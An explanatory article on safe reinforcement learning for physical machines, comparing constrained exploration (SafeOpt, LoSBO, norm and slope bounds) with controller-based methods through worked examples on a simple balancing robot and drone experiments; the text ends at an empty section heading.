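# Constrained exploration and controller-based reinforcement learning: two routes to safe learning on physical systems

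## Learning a controller by trial on a physical machine

Reinforcement learning obtains a controller for a machine by trial and error. A controller, called a policy in the reinforcement-learning literature, is a rule that turns measurements of the machine into commands for its motors. Engineers have traditionally derived controllers from equations of motion. A reinforcement-learning program instead starts with a poor rule, sends commands, scores the results, and adjusts the rule so that it issues high-scoring commands more often. Much of this learning happens in simulation, where a fall does no damage. On a real machine, early mistakes can break parts and sometimes hurt bystanders. Research on safe learning aims to prevent this harm while still letting the controller improve.

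*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example, a four-legged robot with a body 15 centimetres across that learns to walk back and forth in a small arena. The robot's state is everything one would need to know now, besides the coming commands, to predict its motion. Sensors and an overhead camera supply much of this as 24 numbers, including the angle and speed of every joint. Each command consists of eight desired joint positions, one for each hip and knee. Commands depend on the latest measurements, which depend on earlier commands, and this feedback loop means the effects of a small fault in the control rule can compound. The reward, the score for a single time step, is the distance the robot has moved in the wanted direction since the previous step, and it does not account for heat, cracked plastic or worn feet.

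The robot learned to walk competently in about an hour with each of two quite different learning algorithms. To find better commands than those it already has, the program must explore by issuing commands whose results it cannot yet predict. One of the algorithms starts with a period of purely random commands. Lupu and colleagues shortened this period from the software's default of 5,000 steps to 2,000, about four minutes, partly because random motion could damage the robot, and the rewards afterwards were comparable. During the robot's development, hip covers still fractured, leg housings cracked, feet wore through, and one leg broke in the middle of a session. This happened even though the robot was designed to withstand rough use, with oversized motors and joints that cannot swing one leg into another. Its designers warn that more complex robots could require substantially more effort.

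Controllers trained in simulation still need trials on hardware. When the same team moved controllers from simulation to the robot, all of them walked in the right direction, but the one that did best in simulation ranked only sixth on the real robot. Some earlier controllers had earned high rewards in simulation by jittering the robot's feet, which moved the simulated robot forward but not the real one.

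The usual way to explore is to add an independent random number to the command at every time step, so a motor may be pushed one way and an instant later the other way. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the resulting shaky motion on three real robots, along with the risk of motor damage and extra wear. Successive pushes can also cancel, in which case the robot shakes without reaching any new state. Smoother exploration helps with the wear, but it does less about the larger danger of harmful actions and may add to it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that exploration which follows one coherent plan for a long time could do more harm than scattered random actions.

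"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) listed "safe exploration" among five practical research problems and gave the topic much of its present framing. In its example, programmers can hard-code a robot helicopter to gain altitude whenever it nears the ground. Such rules work when the possible failures are few and all known in advance. For more complicated cases, the paper sketched other options, two of which recur in current methods. The program could explore freely within a region where even the worst action has a bounded or recoverable effect, or it could take only actions from which a trusted controller can still recover.

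In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an early work on the engineering side, Perkins and Barto (2002) limited a program to learning when to switch among several controllers, which they had designed so that any order of switching was safe. Control theory and reinforcement learning nevertheless developed separately for a long time. Control theorists used a model of the machine to prove guarantees under known operating conditions, while reinforcement learning researchers used data to build methods that adapted to a wide range of conditions but had few guarantees. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) brought both approaches into one formulation, which combines prior knowledge and data to produce a controller that should respect stated limits. They report that the literature on safe reinforcement learning had by then grown from tens of publications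 to over a thousand in a few years. They also argue that a safety guarantee can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem's formulation.

### A system small enough to check by hand

Most of the ideas can be worked through on a machine with a single number for its state:

next x = 1.2x + u + w

Here x is the state, u is the command, and w is an unpredictable disturbance of at most 0.1 in either direction. The safety limit is |x| ≤ 1. For example, x could be the lean of a balancing robot, scaled so that the robot hits the floor at 1. The factor 1.2 then represents gravity, which increases any lean by a fifth per step without a command or disturbance. With u = 0 and a constant disturbance of 0.1, a robot that starts upright leans 0.99 after six steps and would reach 1.29 after the seventh.

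The controller u = −0.7x changes the picture. Substituting it gives

next x = 1.2x − 0.7x + w = 0.5x + w

so the lean halves at each step, apart from the disturbance. From the worst permitted start, x = 1, the next lean is at most 0.6, the one after at most 0.4, then 0.3, and the bound settles towards 0.2. The limit holds at every step, for every disturbance of the permitted size. This makes u = −0.7x an initial safe controller, meaning a controller known to be safe before learning starts, even if it performs poorly.

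It still leaves something to learn. The command u = −1.2x would cancel the lean and leave only the latest disturbance, at most 0.1, but at a lean of 1 it sends −1.2, where the milder controller sends −0.7. Whether the stronger response is better depends on the reward. Random commands are a bad way to find out, because at x = 0.5 a random command of 0.5 gives a next lean of 1.1, and the robot falls even without a disturbance.

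### What "safe" can mean

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected five definitions of "safe" in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ranging from never reaching a state that people have labelled unsafe to acting in line with human desires. Most published guarantees for physical machines concern a limit that holds at every moment, a cap on expected cost, or stability.

The simplest of these is a limit that must hold at every moment. For the balancing robot, it requires |x| ≤ 1 at each step of each trial. A trial is one run of one controller on the real machine, from start to reset. Any moment outside the limit is a violation. Brunke and colleagues call this kind of limit a hard constraint. They distinguish it from a probabilistic constraint, which must hold with at least a stated probability, and from a soft constraint, which a penalty encourages but does not enforce.

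An expected-cost budget works differently. The designer attaches a cost c to each step, for instance 1 outside the limit and 0 inside it, adds up the costs over a trial, and averages over all the ways the trial could go:

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular formulations because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so many existing methods carry over. However, a limit on the average can allow rare but serious violations. A controller that stays within the limit in 99 trials out of 100 and spends ten steps outside it in the remaining one has an expected cost of 0.1. It meets a budget of d = 0.1, but if x = 1 is the floor, that one trial may destroy the robot. The budget still limits the risk to one trial in ten, since the probability of any violation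 in a trial cannot exceed the expected number of violating steps. That might be acceptable for scuffed feet, but it is a poor standard for falls, especially as learning may take hundreds of trials.

A system is stable if bounded disturbances cause only bounded motion, and a controller that makes it stable is called a stabilising controller. The bound on the motion can be any size, so a stabilising controller does not guarantee that the robot stays within the limit. For example, the controller u = −0.25x gives next x = 0.95x + w. Without disturbances, the lean shrinks by a twentieth each step, so the system is stable. Yet under a steady push of 0.1 the lean approaches 2, and a robot that starts upright crosses the limit at the fourteenth step. If the pushes are instead independent random draws, equally likely anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, they mostly cancel. The expected number of steps outside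 the limit in a 100-step trial is then below 0.001, so under this assumption about the disturbances the controller meets almost any budget.

Conversely, an unstable controller can stay within the limit for a whole trial, as u = 0 does in a six-step trial that starts upright. This matters because experimenters often judge a controller by a trial of fixed length. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned a four-rotor drone and counted a controller as safe if its measured performance stayed above a threshold. They argued that such controllers are likely to be stable if the trial is long enough, since unstable ones typically score much lower. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, treat stability and respect for limits as separate guarantees, each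 with its own kind of mathematical certificate, and list satisfying both under an uncertain model as an open problem.

According to Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, many algorithms for constrained problems ensure safety only at convergence and may violate the constraints during learning. Such violations are harmless in simulation but dangerous on hardware. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, therefore tolerate poor performance during learning but require safety in every episode, or trial. Both papers prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within its budget in every episode. This does not guarantee that the machine never crosses a limit.

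### Two routes from a safe start

Two families of methods try to keep a machine safe while it learns. In constrained exploration, each new trial, state or action must first be certified safe from data and stated assumptions. In controller-based reinforcement learning, the program starts from a safe controller that engineers designed by analysis and improves it within limits meant to keep it safe.

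For the balancing robot, the controller can be written as u = −kx, so that learning means choosing the gain k. Both methods might start at k = 0.7. Constrained exploration does not require knowing the factor 1.2. The program runs a trial at 0.7, records the result, and assumes that nearby gains produce similar results. It may then certify 0.75, try it, and use the new data to certify a gain slightly further out. In the controller-based method, an engineer uses the equation to find the safe gains before learning starts. The limit holds from any permitted start if |1.2 − k| + 0.1 ≤ 1, which gives gains from 0.3 to 2.1. The engineer builds the learning program so that it can produce only gains in that range. The program may then try them in any order, even a new one at every step, with no further check. This guarantee depends on the equation being accurate. If the true factor were 1.4, a gain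 of 0.3 would make the lean grow by a tenth per step.

The drone experiments of Berkenkamp and colleagues used the first route, constrained exploration. Their method needed no model of the drone, only the form of the controller and one set of safe, low-performance starting settings. The certification mattered because an unrestricted search of the same kind tests the settings expected to give the most information. These are typically far from the starting settings, so the search often tests unstable controllers early on. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example of the second route, controller-based reinforcement learning. It starts with a stabilising controller and attaches the learned part through a structure that, under stated conditions on the machine, preserves stability for every value of the adjustable parameters, whatever the reward or the training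 data.

A method needs more than a good starting controller to belong to the second route. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) added a learned command to that of a hand-designed controller, partly because they saw exploration as a safety concern. But Barbara and colleagues observe that schemes of this type usually do not enforce stability once the learned part is active. Learning can therefore make the system unstable even when it starts from a good controller.

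Both routes usually rely on an initial safe controller, and for the first route this is almost a logical necessity. Vignola and colleagues note that without structural assumptions about the unknown machine, no controller can be certified, including the first one. They therefore assume that at least one controller meets the cost budget, with some margin, under every model the prior knowledge allows. Wendl and colleagues assume a cautious controller, obtained from earlier data or a simulator, and keep it as a fallback that takes over when the predicted cost of a trial is about to exceed the budget.

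The second route starts with a controller derived from design equations that apply only over a limited range. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (2026) describes a common practice in robotics, where engineers design the controller for a straight-line approximation of the true equations around one operating point. This controller stabilises the machine near that point, but controllers that stabilise it from every state are rarely available. For the one-number robot, a controller that works near the operating point also works from every state, because the robot's true equation is already a straight line. A real balancing robot that has leaned too far is outside the region where its initial controller is safe.

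## Restricting which controller settings may be tried

The simplest form of constrained exploration tests whole controllers, as in the search for a gain k for the balancing robot. Engineers fix the form of the control rule but leave a few numbers in it open, and the program may try only values that it can certify as safe from earlier trials. To do this, it must assume a limit on how quickly results can change from one setting to the next. Without that assumption, a safe trial at k = 0.7 would be no evidence that k = 0.71 is safe.

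### Certifying gains for the balancing robot

With u = −kx, each step multiplies the lean by |1.2 − k|, apart from the disturbance, so the safety of a gain depends on the margin

g(k) = 1 − |1.2 − k|

The safe gains, from 0.3 to 2.1, are those with a margin g of at least 0.1, the size of the largest disturbance. The program cannot calculate g without the factor 1.2, but it can measure g. For example, an experimenter might release the robot at a lean of 0.5 in a quiet room, where disturbances stay below 0.025, and divide the next lean by 0.5. One minus the absolute value of the result is within 0.05 of the true margin.

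Suppose the engineer also knows that g changes by at most 1 per unit of k. This slope bound follows from the strength of the motor alone. Raising the gain by 0.1 changes the command at a lean of 1 by 0.1, and so changes the next lean by 0.1, whatever the true value of the factor 1.2. After a trial at gain k, the program may certify another gain k′ if

measured g(k) − 0.05 − |k′ − k| ≥ 0.1

The 0.05 covers the measurement error, and |k′ − k| is the most that the margin can fall between the two gains. If the readings happen to be exact, and the program always moves to the upper edge of the certified range, four trials go as follows:

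| Trial | Gain | Measured margin | Highest certified gain afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.45 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.15 | 2.05 |

The program certifies gains from 0.35 to 2.05, while the true limits are 0.3 and 2.1. It stops 0.05 short of the upper limit because it must allow for the measurement error.

Both the safety and the speed of this method depend on the assumed slope bound. With an assumed slope of 0.5, the first trial would certify every gain from 0 to 1.4, including k = 0, which means no control at all. With that gain, a robot released at 0.5 hits the floor at the fourth step. An assumed slope of 3 is safe, but the first trial then extends the range by only about 0.12, and the program needs eleven trials to certify a gain of 2, compared with three for the correct slope.

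### Predicting untried settings with a Gaussian process

Under the slope rule, each certificate rests on a single trial and on a hard cap on the measurement error. Most methods of this type instead use Gaussian process regression, which combines all the trials into one prediction and attaches an uncertainty to it. The method treats the unknown values at different settings as random quantities with a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A function κ(a, a′), the kernel, states how closely the values at settings a and a′ go together. A common choice is

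κ(a, a′) = exp(−(a − a′)² / 2ℓ²)

The number ℓ is the length scale. Settings much closer together than ℓ should have nearly the same value, while settings several ℓ apart have almost unrelated ones.

After some trials, the prediction μ(a) for any setting a and its standard deviation s(a) are

μ(a) = κₐᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s(a)² = κ(a, a) − κₐᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ κₐ

Here y lists the measurements, K holds the kernel values between every pair of tried settings, κₐ holds those between a and each tried setting, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements. The second formula does not contain y, so the uncertainty s(a) depends on which settings were tried but not on the measured values. It therefore does not grow if the true function is much rougher than the kernel implies.

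Suppose the model for the balancing robot has a length scale of ℓ = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.05, and one trial at k = 0.7 gives a measured margin of 0.50. The predicted margin at k = 0.8 is then 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.11. At k = 1.2 it is 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.47, although the true margin there is 1. If the program certifies gains whose predicted margin minus two standard deviations is at least 0.1, it certifies the range from 0.51 to 0.89 after this trial. The width of the range is proportional to the length scale. With ℓ = 3, the program would certify gains from 0.13 to 1.27 from the same measurement, even though the lean grows by 7% per step at 0.13.

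### SafeOpt

Bayesian optimisation uses a model of this kind to choose the most useful next trial. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues proposed in 2015, adds the requirement that every trial stay above a safety threshold h. It starts from one or more settings that the user vouches for and repeats five steps:

1. **Bounds.** Compute low(a) = μ(a) − βs(a) and high(a) = μ(a) + βs(a) for every setting, where the factor β sets the degree of caution. Keep the tightest bounds found so far.
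2. **Safe set.** Add every setting a′ for which low(a) − L|a − a′| ≥ h for some a already in the set. L is a slope bound, as in the example above.
3. **Possible maximisers.** Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best: those whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
4. **Possible expanders.** Find the settings in the safe set that might enlarge it. A setting a qualifies if high(a) − L|a − a′| ≥ h for some a′ outside the set, so that a good result at a could certify a′.
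5. **Trial.** Among the possible maximisers and expanders, run the setting with the widest gap between its bounds, and update the model with the result.

The balancing robot example uses β = 2 and L = 1, with the margin g as both the safety function and the performance to maximise. The trial at a gain of 0.7 gives a safe set from 0.4 to 1.0, and the two ends are equally uncertain. Suppose the program tries 1.0 and measures 0.80. The lower bound there rises to 0.69, which extends the safe set to about 1.6. The upper bound at 0.4 is now 0.52, below the 0.69 lower bound at 1.0, so 0.4 can no longer be the best gain. It is still a possible expander, because a good result there could certify lower gains as safe.

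Always testing the most uncertain setting in the safe set would be simpler and also safe, but it would use trials to measure mediocre settings that can neither be the best nor help expand the safe set.

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to several safety functions separate from performance, because a controller with high gains may have a low average error and still overshoot or require more than the motors can deliver. A safety function can also express a limit that must hold at every moment, for instance by returning the smallest distance to an obstacle during the trial.

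They also proved a guarantee. It requires that the starting settings really are safe and that the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve of standard deviation σ. The safety function must belong to the family of functions that the kernel generates, and its norm, a measure of its roughness, must not exceed a known number B. The program must then use

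β = B + 4σ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where γ is the most information that this number of measurements could give about the function, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in the entire run is safe. After a finite number of trials the program also finds a setting within a chosen tolerance of the best one that it can reach safely. It may miss a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region, a case that the later GoSafe method addresses.

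The guarantee covers the noise-free value of the safety function at each setting. If the noise comes from a sensor, a reading below the threshold at a certified setting is a false alarm. But the noise can also include real disturbances and differences in the starting position. A certified setting may then have an acceptable margin on average but still cross the limit in a single trial. A designer who needs the limit to hold in every trial has to raise the threshold to leave room for this variation.

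### Thirty flights of a quadrotor

In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues presented the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The drone had to move one metre sideways, and the team scored five seconds of flight in each trial. Two gains determined the commanded tilt, one acting on the position error and the other on the speed. The drone's software turned this command into motor speeds. It was proprietary, so the team had no accurate model for calculating good gains.

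The program chose from a grid of 10,000 pairs of gains, including some that would certainly have crashed the drone. It used a length scale of 0.05 for each gain and β = 2. The experimenters could not set the safety threshold equal to the starting controller's performance, because then the program could never have certified any neighbouring pair as safe.

In 30 trials the program tried no unsafe pair and found gains that gave a fast, smooth response. The first few trials tested pairs close to the starting one, the next ones spread out to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones refined the search in the best region. An unrestricted search would have begun with an unstable pair. In a later experiment by Berkenkamp and colleagues, with a nonlinear controller and separate safety limits, a search without the safety constraint eventually tried an unsafe setting.

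Unlike SafeOpt as described above, the drone program used no slope bound, because that is one more number to guess. It certified a setting as safe whenever low(a) ≥ h. Berkenkamp and colleagues later proved that this version is also safe, although they could not show that it explores everything within reach. More importantly, the program fixed β at 2. The formula for β requires the norm bound B, which the team did not derive, so the safety theorem does not cover these 30 flights. They are evidence that the procedure worked on one drone with one set of assumptions about smoothness.

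### Testing the shortcut

In practice, β has usually been a constant. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues found values of 2, 3 and 4 in published work and knew of no implementation that used the theoretical bound. Berkenkamp and colleagues had themselves noted that a constant roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not over the whole run. Even if that limit holds, it is much weaker, since a 99% guarantee for each trial may leave only 70% over thirty trials.

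To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions, each with a known norm of 10, and ran several versions of SafeOpt 10,000 times on every function, with 20 trials per run. With β = 2, just under 4% of runs produced violations on average, but the worst function produced them in 2,862 of its 10,000 runs. The table also includes LoSBO, an alternative from the same paper that relies on a slope bound. Final performance is the share of the possible gain above the safety threshold.

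| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, fixed β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm bound (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
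| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

These functions are artificial and fairly bumpy, so the percentages do not carry over to any particular machine. I also don't think they show that the drone flights were reckless, because the program there used a short length scale, which makes it explore cautiously. But if about 96 runs in 100 are clean even with an invalid bound, one clean run on a drone does not show whether its bound was valid. A user also cannot know beforehand whether their machine resembles the average function or the worst one.

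Fiedler and colleagues point out that tuning β on the machine does not solve this problem. The safety requirement applies from the first trial, so no trials can safely be used to find out whether β is too small.

### Why the norm is hard to know

The guarantee needs a number B that the norm of the safety function does not exceed. A kernel generates functions by adding up copies of itself with different centres and weights:

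f(a) = Σ αᵢ κ(a, aᵢ), with ‖f‖² = Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ κ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The norm ‖f‖ grows with the height of the function, and it grows steeply if the function has wiggles much shorter than the length scale. The mathematics is well understood, but engineers do not describe machines in these terms, though they may know a motor's maximum torque or the mass of an arm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known expressions for the norm and found none that would let an engineer use such knowledge to calculate an upper bound on it in realistic cases.

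Trials alone cannot supply the bound either. A program can compute the smallest norm of any function that passes through a set of exact measurements, but the true function's norm may be much larger, because the function may do anything between the measured points. In the example, an exact margin of 0.5 at k = 0.7 implies that the norm is at least 0.5 but gives no upper limit.

No finite B is correct for the balancing robot, because its margin, 1 − |1.2 − k|, has a sharp corner at k = 1.2, and every function in the bell-shaped kernel's family is smooth. Corners like this can easily arise when a safety function measures the worst moment of a trial, because a small change of setting can shift that moment from one part of the motion to another.

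The norm also covers regions that the program will never visit. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that settles if its state is multiplied by 0.9999 at each step but grows without limit if the factor is 1.0001. A safety function based on the distance travelled changes abruptly between the two. The function therefore tends to be roughest in the unsafe region, and a norm bound for the whole range of settings makes the program too cautious in the safe region, where the function is smooth.

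Choosing a very large B for safety can prevent learning. In the table, 30% of runs never started with the correct bound of 10, compared with 68% when the bound was doubled to 20.

### Replies and their assumptions

Part of the problem was that the theoretical β is hard to compute, since γ refers to the most informative measurements possible. Fiedler and colleagues replaced it with a formula that uses only the measurements actually taken. For a noise variance σ² of at most 1, it reads

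β = B + √(ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

when σ is also a valid sub-Gaussian bound on the noise. This is the formula behind the rows of the table with a norm bound, and with the correct B it produced no violations. For the balancing robot after one trial, with δ = 0.01, the square root comes to 3.9. Even the smallest conceivable norm, 0.5, then gives β = 4.4, more than twice the usual shortcut, and the first trial certifies gains from about 0.62 to 0.78 instead of 0.51 to 0.89. With B = 10, β is 13.9. The lower bound then falls to −0.20 at the very gain that the program has just tested, so the trial certifies nothing new.

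The formula makes the calculation rigorous, but the user still has to supply B, and the kernel must be suitable. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, violations returned even though the program had the true norm.

#### Using a slope bound instead

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, drops the norm from the safety check. (A Lipschitz constant is a slope bound.) It certifies a setting a′ after a measurement y at setting a if

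y − E − L|a − a′| ≥ h

where E is a cap on the measurement error. This is the rule from the first example, with L = 1, E = 0.05 and h = 0.1. The Gaussian process still decides which certified setting to try, but it has no say in what counts as safe. A poor kernel or a small β can therefore waste trials but cannot cause a violation. If L and E are correct, safety is certain and not just probable. In exchange, LoSBO loses SafeOpt's proof that the program will eventually find the best reachable setting.

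In the simulations, LoSBO also performed slightly better than SafeOpt, and almost none of its runs failed to start. The comparison somewhat favoured LoSBO, because the experimenters computed the slope bound from the true function, which nobody has on a real machine. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that the slope and the noise bound are also usually unknown, and that estimating a slope is itself a delicate problem. An estimate from trials would also come too late, because those trials would already have to be safe.

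Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, answer that a slope at least has a meaning engineers can check, and that it might come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. I find this persuasive for the balancing robot, where the slope of 1 follows from the strength of the motor, but it depends on a good choice of safety function. Suppose the experimenter had instead recorded the lean after twenty steps from a start of 0.5. Without disturbances, and as long as nothing stops the fall, this is 0.5 × |1.2 − k|²⁰. Its slope is 10 at k = 0.2, where the robot is just at the edge of stability, and about 320 at k = 0. With a slope bound that large, a program could only try settings very close to those it had already tested. Measuring how much the lean shrinks over a single step avoids the problem, but the experimenter must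 know that one step is enough to judge this machine.

#### Estimating the norm from trials

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate it as the trials proceed. Their program generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise. Because it constructs these functions, it can compute the norm of each. After setting aside a small number of the largest norms, it uses one near the top of the list as B. A neural network trained on similar artificial functions supplies a second estimate, which can raise B but not lower it. As trials accumulate, the random functions can vary less between the measured points, and the estimate usually becomes tighter.

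The safety proof assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution, so the true function's norm must be typical of the functions the program generates. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the function, and that nobody has access to the distribution the true function comes from. Their earlier PACSBO method made the related assumption that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of the true function.

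The strength of the guarantee also depends on the chosen probabilities. With the values used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence, that an entire run is safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. The remaining risk of up to 11% would be high for a machine that a single violation can destroy. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low only twice, so the method may do better than its guarantee, at least on functions generated much like the random ones the method itself uses.

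On hardware, the team tuned two gains of a controller that balances a Furuta pendulum, a rod on the end of a rotating arm. All 30 trials were safe, and performance improved considerably. The experiment was about the same scale as the drone experiment a decade earlier, but it used a norm estimated from data instead of a fixed β.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, who come from both sides of this exchange, state in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) that the norm problem still has no general solution. Their method computes the smallest-norm function for finer and finer grids of measurements, fits a curve to the growth of its norm, and extrapolates to the limit. It has a firmer theoretical basis than earlier estimates. It would also expose a case like the balancing robot's corner, because there the norms would keep growing without limit. However, it does not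 cover the common bell-shaped kernel, and it needs noise-free measurements at points that are all safe to test. It therefore suits an engineer who wants to approximate a complicated controller that already runs on a computer, but not trials on an untested machine.

#### Accepting some violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) drops all assumptions about the safety function. Its method adjusts the safety margin according to how often recent trials have violated the limit, and keeps the share of violations below a target the user sets. When the safety feedback is noisy, this guarantee holds with a chosen probability and requires a bound on how often large errors in the feedback occur.

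The target violation rate cannot be zero. At 10%, a series of 30 trials may include three violations. That rate can be reasonable if a violation means that a robot misses a step and an assistant puts it back, but it is of little use if the first violation breaks the machine. Fiedler and colleagues note that when crashes do little harm, a method that tolerates a few of them may find better controllers because it can try riskier settings.

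### More than a few settings

SafeOpt checks every candidate on a grid. With 100 values for each of the drone's two gains, the grid had 10,000 candidates. Three gains would give a million and six would give a trillion. A coarser grid would have fewer candidates, but the nearest untried one may then be too far away to certify as safe. Fiedler and colleagues put the practical limit at about three settings.

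They also proposed a variant of LoSBO without a grid. The slope rule certifies a ball of settings around each tried setting as safe, with a radius that depends on how well the trial went. The program can search each ball with standard numerical methods and try the most promising point it finds. Tokmak and colleagues instead divide the space into small cubes around the tried settings, each with its own grid and norm estimate. In simulation they adjusted up to eight numbers this way, each a constant added to one motor command of an already trained controller. Ordinary SafeOpt barely moved from its starting point with six and eight numbers.

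Both approaches reduce the computing effort, but reducing the number of trials is harder. A trial that certifies settings within a radius of 0.35 as safe covers 38% of a unit square, but in eight dimensions the same radius covers less than a thousandth of the unit cube. A program can still improve a controller with eight settings by following a promising direction from the start, but it will not map the safe region as the drone program did.

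This helps explain why engineers have mostly used the method to tune a few numbers in a controller they have already designed. Bayesian optimisation in general is well established for that purpose. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that used it on hardware, most from the past decade. It also finds that the field has no standard set of test problems for control, so it is hard to say which safe variant would do best on a given machine.

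Recent work keeps the structure of SafeOpt but varies the bounds. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) reports 200 trials without a violation on a simulated Franka robot arm with two tuning parameters. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) derives its bounds in another way, but its safety theorem still starts from a set of settings that the user knows to be safe. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) extends the approach to groups of machines, but the user must still supply a norm bound, which must hold for every machine and every trial. Fiedler and colleagues mention ongoing hardware work, using slope bounds, on a controller that keeps a car on its intended path.

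Engineers can also combine trials with what they know about the machine. Stenger and colleagues note that a model can supply the starting settings, and that stability margins calculated from it can serve as extra constraints on the search. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) describes a similar method for tuning the gains of robot joints. Stability is checked by analysis before a trial, and a detector stops the joint if its motion diverges during the trial. This safeguard is deliberately lightweight, and an unsafe trial can still begin. Whether it does harm depends on how early the detector reacts and how quickly the joint can stop.

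## Restricting which states the machine may enter

A program can certify two or three gains one setting at a time, but many learned controllers are neural networks with thousands of adjustable numbers. For these, the program can instead learn a model of how the machine moves and use it to keep the machine out of dangerous states. Each trial then gives evidence about every controller, because they all act on the same machine. For example, measuring how strongly gravity pulls on the balancing robot helps predict what any gain would do.

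### States that no command can save

A machine can be within its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking them. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 2 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 4 metres per second squared. It needs half a metre to stop. If it is still travelling at 2 metres per second when it is 0.4 metres from the wall, it will hit the wall whatever the program commands.

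The balancing robot has such states too if its motor is weak. Suppose the command u cannot exceed 0.25 in either direction. At a lean of 0.8, with a steady push of 0.1, full correction gives a next lean of 1.2 × 0.8 − 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.81. The lean keeps growing and passes the limit of 1 at the ninth step. At a lean of 0.75, the same correction holds the robot steady. The program should therefore treat 0.75 as the edge of the safe region, although the robot only hits the floor at 1.

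In general, a set S of states can be kept safe if it meets two conditions:

- Every state in S is within the limits.
- For every state in S, some available command keeps the next state in S, whatever the permitted disturbance.

Control theorists call a set of states S control invariant if, from every state in S, some command keeps the machine in S at the next step. A machine that starts in S can therefore stay there forever. For the car, with speed v, braking strength b and distance D to the wall, S contains the states with v² ≤ 2bD. A learning program in S may try any command that keeps the machine in S.

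### Commands that are safe for every plausible model

To find these commands, the program needs to predict the next state, and its model is uncertain. Take the balancing robot without the motor limit, at a lean of x = 1. If the true factor is a, the next lean is a + u + w, so the command is safe if

|a + u| + 0.1 ≤ 1

If the engineer knows only that a lies between 1.0 and 1.4, the command must satisfy this condition for every value in that range. The largest factor requires u ≤ 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5, and the smallest requires u ≥ −0.9 − 1.0 = −1.9. Better knowledge of the factor gives the program more freedom:

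| Possible factors | Safe commands at a lean of 1 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | none |
| 1.0 to 1.4 | −1.9 to −0.5 |
| 1.15 to 1.25 | −2.05 to −0.35 |
| exactly 1.2 | −2.1 to −0.3 |

The top row shows why this approach also needs some prior knowledge. If the factor could be anything from 0 to 2, a command strong enough for the largest factor would make the robot fall the opposite way if the factor were the smallest.

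The program narrows the range by measuring the robot's motion. At a lean of 0.8, the unknown disturbance leaves an error of up to 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 in each estimate of the factor. Suppose the disturbance is 0.06 in one step and −0.06 in another. The two steps give ranges of 1.15 to 1.40 and 1.00 to 1.25, and only factors between 1.15 and 1.25 fit both. At a lean of 0.1, the error could be as large as 1, and the program would learn almost nothing about the factor. The informative states are often near the limit, so a program that stays far from it learns slowly.

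### Testing controllers on sampled models

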